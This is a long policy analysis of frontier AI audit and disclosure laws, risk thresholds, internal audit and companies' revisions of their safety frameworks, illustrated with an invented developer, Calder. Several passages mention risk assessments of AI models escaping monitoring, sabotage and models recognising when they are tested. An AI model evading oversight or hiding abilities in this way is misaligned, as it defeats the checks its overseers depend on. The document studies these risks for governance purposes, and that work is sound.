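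The sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It is narrower than the June draft because it makes the audit yearly and reserves IVOs for the very largest developers. According to BillTrack50, it would also displace state laws that impose new auditing duties. NetChoice was criticizing the June draft, so its criticism doesn't establish whether industry finds the July version less aggressive.

The patchwork argument is a good argument for a single audit that every jurisdiction accepts. It is weaker as a description of the present. Illinois is still the only state that requires an audit of frontier developers, so no company yet faces conflicting state audits.

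### Cost, delay and smaller companies

Andreessen Horowitz, the California Chamber of Commerce and the groups behind the joint letter all warned of heavy compliance costs in 2024, but none gave a figure for an audit. In its letter, CTA cites a cost of up to $1 billion to businesses in California, from a California Chamber analysis of a different bill, SB 7, under which employers would have needed more staff time to handle appeals against automated decisions. That figure is irrelevant to the cost of auditing a frontier developer, and CTA doesn't explain how the Chamber calculated it.

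California's final law and the June 2026 federal draft both place their heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. If an audit cost $5 million, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would equal about 1 percent of revenue for the smallest of these developers and a far smaller share for the largest.

The companies' statements also suggest that the burden is manageable. In July 2024, Anthropic called its safety framework a reasonable burden for any company able to spend $100 million on training a model. In August, when SB 1047 included yearly audits, Amodei wrote that complying with the bill was likely feasible for companies like Anthropic. A year later, OpenAI told Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs but that early-stage teams often could not.

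TechNet (2025) and its allies made the fullest complaint about cost. They called for deleting all audit requirements from AB 1018, a bill on automated-decision systems, arguing that companies could assess themselves and that audit fees would be a windfall for a few auditors. They also expected companies to pass the cost on to customers. CTA thought the bill would cover small enterprises and firms outside the technology industry, for which a fixed audit fee would be a much heavier burden than for a frontier developer.

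Delay is a weaker objection than cost, at least for the American texts. Miller reports that business groups thought audits could slow or even stop the development of new automated-decision tools. For frontier models, this concern applies best to the certificate requirement that SB 1047 briefly contained in June 2024. Yearly audits don't hold up releases, but they take up the time of safety staff, who might otherwise be testing the next model. The letters to legislators quoted above contain no estimate of that time.

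Opponents have put more effort into arguing that the rules would entrench the biggest companies. According to *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024), Meta warned in its June 2024 letter that SB 1047 would discourage companies from releasing open-source models and leave the market with only a handful. The AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development, also expected greater reliance on proprietary systems. Andreessen Horowitz argued that large software companies have "armies of lawyers", while a startup would have to pay outside counsel.

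The investors were right that SB 1047's test, a training cost of $100 million, could apply to a young company that had raised a lot of money and earned little. Their claim that at least three existing models exceeded the bill's threshold for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, was weaker. That threshold, 3 × 10²⁵ operations, applied to the computing power used to fine-tune a model that the bill already covered, but Andreessen Horowitz had counted models by the computing power used in their original training.

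Later legislators largely addressed the concern about startups by adding a revenue test. A startup that has raised $1 billion but has only $50 million in revenue would fall below a $500 million threshold. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise the thresholds further by rule.

The revenue test gives open-source developers less protection, because some of the companies that publish their models are very large. But these developers mainly objected to liability for other people's changes to a model and to the duty to be able to shut it down. An audit of whether a developer follows its own framework doesn't add that liability or that duty.

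Exempting smaller companies strengthens the objection that size thresholds miss dangerous models. The California Chamber complained that a threshold based on computing power and cost was both too broad and too narrow, since an efficient, cheap model could be dangerous and escape the law. Newsom made the same argument in his veto message, reproduced by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), saying that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as large ones, or more so. Legislators can't resolve both complaints with a size threshold, because raising it protects startups but leaves more models unexamined, while lowering it does the opposite.

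### Secrets and lawsuits

Auditors need access to information that developers guard closely. BSA warned that an auditor might see trade secrets, handle consumers' personal data, or gain access to the AI system itself, which would be a security risk. TechNet said developers of automated-decision systems would have to risk exposing proprietary information to competitors "if not foreign adversaries". Andreessen Horowitz feared that a rival could obtain an audit report from the state through an ordinary public records request.

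Careful drafting can deal with much of this. The version of SB 1047 that legislators passed allowed a redacted public report. BSA read SB 53 as already letting developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. It saw no such protection for the summary that the auditor would send to the state, but legislators could have added one in a single sentence.

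The strength of the security objection depends on how much access the audit needs. An auditor can use logs and interviews to check whether staff ran a promised test, without a copy of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). Judging whether the safeguards would stop a determined attacker may require close work with the model and its defenses. The objection is therefore weak against the compliance audits that Illinois requires and considerably stronger against an independent risk assessment. Developers already give some outsiders access, as OpenAI did when it agreed to let CAISI evaluate its models, but a company can negotiate the terms of a voluntary agreement.

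Audit findings could also be used in court or by regulators, a worry that Anthropic explained most precisely. SB 1047's audit extended to the duty of reasonable care, under rules written by a state agency, so Amodei saw a risk that the state would use it to enforce its own idea of good safety practice before any harm had happened. Anthropic had opposed such enforcement in July because the field had no settled practices, and first applying its own framework to a product had revealed many ambiguities. Amodei thought the state would probably not use the audit this way, but he found the wording unclear. He wrote that audits might miss the core safety questions if they were run poorly, but could produce clear standards and a working audit profession if they were run well.

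Anthropic's own letters contain the best answer to its objection. In July it proposed that, unless a catastrophe was imminent, the state should punish a developer before any harm only for failing to publish or follow a safety framework, or for making false statements about it. Officials cannot enforce those rules unless they can find out what the company did, and Amodei acknowledged in August that the public and lawmakers had no way to verify this. A compliance audit would provide one. He also listed third-party auditors among the ways to keep regulation adaptable. Anthropic's objection in 2024 was therefore to an audit with an open-ended legal test attached, and SB 53's clause, which covered only the developer's own protocol, would have resolved most of that objection.

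BSA's legal objection to SB 813 is that its voluntary audits would become compulsory in practice. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, the bill would make it relevant that a company had undergone an audit under a standard identified through the state's process. BSA expects companies to buy audits to protect themselves in such lawsuits. It asks for a clause stating that the lack of an audit cannot by itself establish negligence.

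That clause would not help a company whose compulsory audit found a broken promise. The law is meant to create some legal exposure of this kind, since developers would have little reason to change if findings had no consequences. But a developer that fears adverse findings can protect itself by promising less, because an auditor can't find a breach of a commitment the company never made. Objectors could press this point harder than they do. In 2024, Andreessen Horowitz made the related prediction that executives who had to certify risks under penalty of perjury would list every danger their lawyers could think of, making the certificates uninformative.

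### What a pass would tell the public

BSA comes closer than Newsom to arguing that audits would create false confidence. It says state registration would give an IVO credibility with customers, courts and the public, even if the IVO's expertise was poor. The worry is often attributed to Newsom because he wrote that SB 1047 "could give the public a false sense of security", but he was criticizing the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models.

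The objectors' most underused argument may be that the public could read too much into a passed audit. A news report that a company "passed its safety audit" is unlikely to mention that the framework behind the audit may have been weak. Stricter licensing would improve the auditors but wouldn't solve this problem, because even an excellent auditor would be answering a narrow question. Legislators could require auditors to state prominently what the audit did not examine, though readers may ignore the warning.

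However, the same argument applies to BSA's own alternative, which is for companies to rely on risk management programs and internal impact assessments. A developer's assurance that it has assessed itself and found the risk acceptable can create the same false confidence, and nobody outside the company has checked it. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, similarly said in the Washington Examiner's report on the federal draft that doing without IVOs was riskier than relying on them.

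### Who still objects in late 2026

Most active objectors in 2026 are trade groups. NetChoice opposed the Illinois audit requirement in May and criticized the audits in the federal draft in June. The Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress also opposed the Illinois requirement as premature, and BSA opposed SB 813 in August. CTA and TechNet objected in 2025 to bills that are no longer the main subject of debate.

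A trade group's position is a poor guide to what each member thinks. When BSA opposed SB 813, it still listed OpenAI as a member, and OpenAI came to support a legal mandate that same year. BSA's opposition also may not reflect the views of Microsoft, another member.

For the other large companies, the evidence is older and less direct. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and xAI accepted outside testing in some circumstances when they signed the EU code's safety chapter, but that does not commit them to a compulsory audit. Meta opposed SB 1047 and later refused to sign the code. In the published passages of its SB 1047 letter, Meta objects to the bill's testing standards and its effects on open-source developers but does not mention the audit clause. Nvidia signed none of the letters described above and is not a BSA member. This evidence does not show whether these six companies would support or oppose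 an audit required by law at the end of 2026.

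## Disclosures triggered by risk thresholds

California and New York dropped their audit clauses but still require large developers to publish evidence about the safety of their models. Illinois requires both audits and publication. Developers dispute what should trigger the publication requirement, who should read the evidence, and how detailed it should be.

The state laws require a company that meets the compute and revenue criteria to publish a safety framework containing its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Each time it releases a new frontier model, meaning one above the compute threshold, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results.

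The release triggers this report, whether or not the model has crossed a danger threshold. Suppose a model reaches a developer's threshold for biological weapons in April, and the company uses it only internally until November. Under SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the company need not tell the public anything before November. In the meantime, it sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

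| Text | Models covered | Companies with the heavier duties | Who receives the unredacted release report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Nobody; the developer keeps the redacted passages for five years |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Same as California | Same as California | The auditor, from 2028 |
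| EU AI Act | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations; the Commission can add others | No revenue test | The AI Office, from companies that signed the code of practice |
| FRONTIER Act (House bill) | More than 10²⁶ operations | Over 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | The Under Secretary of Commerce |

The three state laws are very similar. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the Illinois thresholds "materially identical" to the other two. New York's bill originally had a second test, a training cost above $100 million, but legislators dropped it to match California, according to MultiState. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is slightly stricter on two points. Developers must describe their frameworks "in detail", and they need the state's agreement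 to depart from the quarterly schedule, whereas California lets them choose another reasonable schedule.

The EU's computing-power threshold is less rigid than the American ones because a developer whose model crosses it can still argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. The U.S. House of Representatives bill adds a higher tier: companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months must hire an IVO.

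### What a count of operations misses

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed this on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Many of the models used "considerably less", according to the passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. The thread also reports Anthropic's clarification that the count includes reinforcement learning. The state laws count that too, so the figures are comparable.

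Kaplan was writing about limits that companies might adopt to slow AI development, not state law, but his point clearly applies there too. SB 53 requires a release report only for a frontier model, so it apparently required none for most of the year's Claude models. Anthropic publishes safety documents called system cards anyway, but a competitor with an equally capable model below the threshold could publish nothing about it.

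Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the LessWrong thread, reads the statement as consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶ operations. One such model is enough to qualify. If so, the company would have to give California a framework and the quarterly summaries. A newcomer that matched the smaller Claude models with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would not have to provide either, whatever its revenue.

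The gap grows as training methods improve. If methods became three times as efficient each year, abilities that take 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ in a year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two, barely above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The threefold rate is only an illustration, but any steady improvement has the same effect.

Legislators expected the thresholds to need updating. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, though the legislature would have to enact them. A 2025 Senate bill described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, subject to a vote of Congress. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, lets the Under Secretary of Commerce only raise the thresholds. It also tells the Under Secretary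 to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency when reviewing them, even though better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold.

Other measures also have problems. Kaplan was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. This would be a voluntary version of a threshold that triggers a demand for safety evidence.

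Loss does not capture the capabilities that reinforcement learning adds. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index. Anthropic would rather combine tests of the finished model's abilities, tests of whether it can escape monitoring, and measures of how much AI contributes to building new AI.

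Most of those measures depend on how well someone runs the tests, whereas a count of operations is hard to miscount or falsify. Kaplan's disclosure is therefore a reason to lower Koessler and colleagues' first filter rather than abandon it. Legislators could also require a report on every major model from any company that spends enough on AI. The FRONTIER Act has a spending test, but a company must pass the compute test as well, so one that spends enough but falls below the compute threshold still isn't covered.

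### A cap on the probability of harm

A risk threshold states directly how much danger is too much. Let H be the harm in a year that would not have happened without the model, s a level of severity, and p the highest acceptable probability of exceeding it. The model is within the threshold if

P(H > s) ≤ p.

The American laws already define catastrophic risk with a value for severity (s) of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, but they give no value for probability (p). A risk counts if it is "foreseeable and material", so one company could treat a yearly chance of 1 in 100 as immaterial while another treats 1 in 100,000 as material.

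Adding a number would not settle matters, as Calder's new model illustrates. Suppose the law caps the yearly probability of a biological attack with more than 50 casualties at 1 in 1,000. Calder's staff and an outside assessor both estimate the risk by multiplying three quantities: how many people seriously try to use the model for an attack, what share of them get past the filters, and how much the model raises each one's chance of success. For small probabilities, the product is close to the chance of at least one attack. All the figures are invented.

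| Quantity | Calder's staff | Outside assessor |
|---|---|---|
| People who try each year | 20 | 50 |
| Share who get past the filters | 5% | 10% |
| Added chance of a successful attack for each | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Yearly probability | 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000 | 0.5%, or 1 in 200 |

Neither side was careless, and each pair of inputs differs by at most a factor of 2.5, but the results differ by a factor of ten and fall on opposite sides of the cap.

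More testing would reduce some of this uncertainty. Attacks by hired specialists give evidence of how well the filters work. For the last input, the Frontier Model Forum describes threat simulations, in which novices attempt a core sequence of steps in an attack, with and without the model, and researchers compare their success rates. But these trials can't directly measure a rate as low as 0.05 percent. If nobody in a group of n people succeeds, the true rate is probably below about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence, so ruling out a rate above 0.05 percent would take around 6,000 novices. Researchers therefore have to test easier intermediate steps and infer the rest. Testing the model also can't show how many people will try to misuse it.

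To avoid part of this problem, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use a risk threshold to work out a capability threshold, then rely mainly on the capability threshold when making decisions. In the example, the staff's first two inputs would allow the model to add up to 0.1 percent to each attacker's chance of success, while the assessor's would allow only 0.02 percent. Someone would still have to settle the disagreement, but could do so once, in advance, rather than under pressure before every release. A regulator should arguably make that choice, since a company has an obvious reason to prefer the higher limit.

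How much certainty a law should require also depends on what happens when a developer crosses the threshold. Blocking a release on the assessor's estimate could keep a useful and safe model off the market, whereas if Calder only has to show its evidence, a false alarm takes some staff time and reveals a little confidential information. A disclosure duty can therefore reasonably apply when any credible estimate exceeds the cap, even though a release ban probably shouldn't.

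The FRONTIER Act's test of benefits against risk can produce a different result from a cap. Suppose an attack would do $50 billion of harm. The expected harm is $25 million a year on the staff's estimate and $250 million on the assessor's. If the model brings $1 billion a year in benefits, it passes the Act's test on both estimates, even though the assessor puts its risk five times over the cap. The Act's test lets a popular model carry more risk than an unpopular one, whereas a cap limits the danger to the people exposed to it, however useful the model is.

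It can be unclear whether a threshold applies to a company or to a single model. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. According to Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic stated in a securities filing on November 10 that it had met this threshold, judging by its rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic assessed, with uncertainty, that this model had not. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the filing concerns the company and the system card concerns one model. A law that required disclosure at such a threshold would have to specify which it meant.

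### Showing the evidence to outsiders

Developers reasonably object that risk estimates are too uncertain to publish. A figure like "1 in 2,000" looks more exact than it is, and a plaintiff could quote it in court after an accident. But a safety case need not depend on a single figure, and outsiders can find faults in its argument without a better estimate of their own.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI's effect on AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, which METR considered weak evidence because of the sample size and the coarseness and framing of the questions. METR did not need to show that the model was dangerous to reach this verdict. Such criticism is uncomfortable for a developer to invite, but a safety case is meant to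 attract it.

The objection about hazardous detail gets stronger as models improve. If a model is weak, a developer can argue that it can't do the dangerous task, and the evidence is a list of failed tests, most of which are of little use to an attacker. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* describes how companies justify releases partly by citing upper bounds on a model's risk, and how the benchmarks that supply those bounds are running out. If a model passes the tests, the developer has to argue instead that its safeguards will hold. The evidence then includes how the filters work and which attacks got through, which is the kind of detail that Calder's lawyers wanted to redact.

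The usual answer is redaction, which California, New York and Illinois allow on similar terms. The FRONTIER Act also lets a developer redact its "risk-prevention mechanisms", which could cover most of an argument about safeguards. In exchange, the developer must send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. California and New York don't require this for release reports, so a developer there largely decides for itself whether its redactions are justified.

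METR's work with developers in 2026 shows how outsiders can check redactions. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) assessed the redactions against four criteria, including their scope. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR could tell readers that the companies had held back nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted in the report.

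METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR published its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing. But they can't check METR's reasoning, and METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

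Confidential filing avoids this problem by giving officials the full evidence. California and New York exempt summaries of internal-use risks from their public records laws, so rivals cannot obtain those documents by requesting them from the state, as Andreessen Horowitz feared they could. Leaks remain a worry, and each additional recipient makes them more likely. The FRONTIER Act would let every state attorney general opt in to receive the same kind of summary, so dozens of offices could hold it. The 2025 Senate bill would go much further and make developers hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Leaked weights would give away the model itself, which is more serious than the embarrassment a leaked summary might cause.

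Officials rarely need the weights. Even an official who wants to test the filters by attacking them can usually do so on the running model. Confidential filing achieves little if the agency has nobody who can find flaws in a safety case, and that problem is harder to solve. New York at least addresses the cost by charging large developers for administering the law.

### The incentive to test weakly

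A threshold that depends on a developer's own tests gives the developer a reason to test badly. If Calder skips the biology tests, or runs them with low-effort prompts, it may never find out that its model has crossed the threshold. The state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they exempt reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that has barely tested its model may be able to report honestly that it found nothing alarming. It can also change its thresholds if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

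A small difference in wording can leave this gap open. SB 53 requires a quarterly summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. Read literally, this requires nothing of a company that made no assessment, although its framework must still describe how it assesses and manages such risks. The FRONTIER Act requires a quarterly summary of "an assessment", which implies that the company must make one.

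Even a developer that tests in good faith may do it poorly. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy warned in a request for research proposals that capability evaluations are not on track for the role policymakers expect them to play. Policies that require a company to act when a model has a certain capability depend on accurate measurement of that capability.

Testing at fixed intervals would prevent developers from choosing when to test. METR's pilot worked roughly this way, assessing all four companies over the same four weeks, from February 16 to March 16, instead of waiting for any of them to launch a model. Anthropic's proposal for a public risk report at least every six months would have a similar effect. Either schedule would still need to be combined with the reviews Brundage and colleagues want after major changes.

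Intervals don't address how thoroughly a developer tests its model, so a report also has to state how many hours the testers spent, what tools the model had, and whether the testers tried to draw out abilities it did not show at first. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to bring in evaluators from several outside organizations, with access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams. With that access, the evaluators could see whether a test was serious. But the plan is voluntary, and a company with something to hide is unlikely to copy it.

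A legislature could instead reverse the burden of proof, so that a model above the compute threshold is presumed dangerous until good tests show otherwise. The EU code takes a small step in this direction by making developers treat a missing outside evaluation as additional uncertainty. A full presumption would be harsh on developers while tests are unreliable, because the tests would fail to show that some harmless models are safe. If the presumption applied only to disclosure, though, the developers of those models would have to do little more than write a longer report, and every developer would have a reason to test well.

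## Internal risk management and self-assessment

BSA and TechNet opposed audits and proposed that companies assess themselves instead. SB 53 also starts from the developer's own work because frontier companies hold much of the technical expertise, as Singer and colleagues explain in the Carnegie report on the law. How much checking the public needs depends on how well companies manage risk without being required to.

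### What a developer can do that an auditor can't

Speed is the developer's clearest advantage. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety framework, in an unreleased model called Astra. Staff had run the tests over the previous few days and reached that conclusion the night before, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Calder's auditor, by comparison, reported in September on tests that staff had run in April.

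Staff also see far more than outside auditors do. They have the intermediate versions of the model, the failed training runs and the monitoring logs, and they can change the training halfway through if a test goes badly. Anthropic (2026) supported a long laboratory trial to learn more about biological risk, and found that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. But Anthropic also found that its models now pass most of the biology tests that staff can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, though the tests don't show that the risk is high either. These inconclusive results make the speed of internal testing less of an advantage.

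A developer can act on its own findings without waiting for an outside party. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). An auditor under the Illinois law could not have ordered the pause. The pause applies to general release, and Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable.

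Voluntary measures can also spread. Anthropic says its framework pushed it to build better filters against weapons-related requests, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own in 2023. Amodei says that when a recruit joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Anthropic has an interest in presenting its influence this way, though the later frameworks do exist.

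### From a test result to the boardroom

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the parts that companies' frameworks share, including a testing schedule, some internal and external oversight, and a procedure for updates. The process starts with tests, and staff compare the results with a capability threshold. Some thresholds are fairly concrete, such as the one in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) for models that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science background make a chemical or biological weapon.

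Some capability thresholds require considerable estimation. Anthropic's threshold for AI-assisted research is met if AI capabilities improve, or Anthropic expects them to improve, at double the normal rate, and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, so effective scale grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double that rate, two years of growth happen in one, so effective scale grows 9 × 9 = 81 times. Testing a model does not measure this growth, so staff have to estimate how fast the field would have moved without AI's help.

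Crossing a threshold triggers safeguards. Anthropic's safeguards for the weapons threshold include filters, controls on who can get exemptions from the filters, testers hired to attack them, and bounties for outsiders who find a way through.

To decide whether safeguards are good enough, Anthropic has specialists draft a risk report, which colleagues criticize before the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" rule on whether it is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, receive the report after that decision. They have to approve it only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models create much of the risk anyway.

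OpenAI's leadership can override its internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group. In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, recommends ending that power. The institute also found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of executives, and it recommends that Meta set up a way to audit its framework.

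### Internal audit and the three lines of defense

Banks and other large companies deal with this problem by dividing the work among three groups, known as the three lines of defense. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) adapts the model to AI developers. At Calder, the first line would be the research and product teams, which run the biology tests and are responsible for the risk. The second line, a separate risk team, would set the testing rules and challenge the results. The third line, internal auditors, would take no part in either job. They would check that the first two lines are working and report directly to the board, so that directors hear about problems even if the chief executive doesn't want them to.

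Calder's staff tested a version of the model three weeks older than the one they had promised to test. The risk team should have caught this by comparing version numbers. If it didn't, an internal auditor could have found the mistake within weeks, well before the outside auditor's September report, and asked why the risk team missed it.

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argues that an internal audit team could identify ineffective risk practices, give the board more accurate information, and receive reports from whistleblowers. Schuett also notes that the team adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on its members' ability to spot bad practices. Capture is the most serious of these drawbacks for the audit debate, because an internal auditor's salary and career depend on the company even when the auditor reports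 to the board.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses how to staff an audit team to balance independence against information security. Employees can read sensitive code with little added risk of a leak, while a hired firm is more independent but requires the company to trust more people. The paper also considers how much technical information the auditors need and how often they should conduct audits.

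Few developers have committed to any of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks for the nonprofit SaferAI, and seven got zero for internal audit. Anthropic promises a regular internal review in its current policy but does not say who carries it out or whether the reviewers report to the board. It also promises a third-party check about once a year, limited to whether the company followed its main procedures. Six companies have, however, agreed under a White House accord to form internal safety teams by December 31, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026).

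### Risk reports and whistleblowers

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The August 2026 edition, *Risk Report* (2026), is structured much like a safety case. Its section on misaligned models bases its argument on eight numbered claims, such as that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and then lists ways the argument could fail. One is that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. The section also includes a review of the assessment written by Claude, Anthropic's own model, which is an odd choice because the report evaluates whether Claude can be trusted.

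At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the unredacted report, so many people could notice if the public version were misleading. They can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and at least one of the executives who receive these reports does not answer to the responsible scaling officer. The board gets a quarterly update. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements in a way that stops staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

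The value of written whistleblower protections depends on the company's conduct. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but that Meta undermined it by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

The policy leaves Anthropic to interpret its own rules. This mattered in November, when, as Zinner noted, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research as a company, though not with Claude Mythos 5.2. One passage of the policy commits Anthropic to outside review of risk reports once the threshold is met, but the detailed rules require review only for a heavily redacted report that covers a model Anthropic judges to have crossed the threshold, so it is unclear whether the November finding obliges the company to bring in a reviewer. The trust can demand a review, but otherwise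 the responsible scaling officer makes judgment calls like this one.

### How companies rewrote their frameworks

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The most contested change lets the company adjust its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

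OpenAI also removed persuasion from the dangers the framework tracks, explaining that such risks don't meet the framework's definition of severe harm and that other policies cover them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing, pointing out that the old framework's top level described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their own interests. The LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* is more favorable, arguing that the new version connects tests to safeguards more clearly and deals better with misaligned models used inside the company. But the post doesn't consider the framework much of a commitment, because it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works.

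In May 2025, the month Anthropic first activated its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, it also narrowed them. The security standard already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. According to Anthropic's policy log (2026), the revision extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, which is hard to accept because the standard is meant to prevent theft of the model, and a skilled employee is one of the more likely people to steal it.

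The largest retreat came in February 2026, when Anthropic revised its safety policy. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the old policy set out the safeguards needed at each level of capability and committed the company to pause if it couldn't provide them. The new version removed that commitment. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes the company blaming "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic also said that one company might not be able to build some of the safeguards alone. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, had judged the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

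Critics disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise by dropping the pause from its policy. Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the change at Anthropic, thinks specific commitments were a mistake from the start and prefers public goals, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic replies that the old policy read as unconditional, and that no Anthropic employee had told him it depended on what rivals did. Both points can be right. Anthropic had always said it would revise the policy, and it published the change with its reasons, so it probably didn't break the letter of the policy. But anyone who took the pause for a firm limit was mistaken. The old policy required safeguards at a threshold for dramatically faster AI research. Less than nine months after dropping the pause, Anthropic announced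 that it had met the current version of that threshold.

Anthropic has a serious argument for the change. If Calder stops work for six months while rivals with weaker safeguards carry on, the public gets the rivals' models and loses Calder's safety research. The argument holds only if the rivals do carry on and Calder's pause persuades no one else to stop. Anthropic therefore still promises to delay development if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

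But every developer can make the same argument by pointing at the others. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Stelling and colleagues had already warned in 2025 that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards fall across the industry. Anthropic itself concludes in its policy, the most detailed of the self-assessment frameworks, that the best solution is probably for third parties to govern all frontier developers and decide whether their safety arguments are adequate.

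Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the institute's panel, goes further, saying in the institute's summary of the index that companies now plan to release models "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". This overstates the case, at least for Anthropic. Its policy says the company would strongly consider pausing even where it has not promised to, and it paused general releases in November.

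Some revisions tightened the rules. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Google DeepMind extended its framework to manipulation, misalignment and internal use of its models, and Meta added detail on how it identifies threats.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation claims in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that all three leading developers have walked back or worked around their commitments. The walk-backs are well documented because companies publish their revisions. The group's other charge, that developers have reinterpreted their own requirements, is harder to judge from outside because a reinterpretation may leave no record.

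### One framework for the law, another for everything else

OpenAI and Anthropic now each have a voluntary safety framework and a separate one for compliance. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet California's law and the EU code. OpenAI (2026) says the older Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025. In *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), it praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies couldn't quietly abandon their commitments. Two months later, it openly dropped the pause pledge from its voluntary framework.

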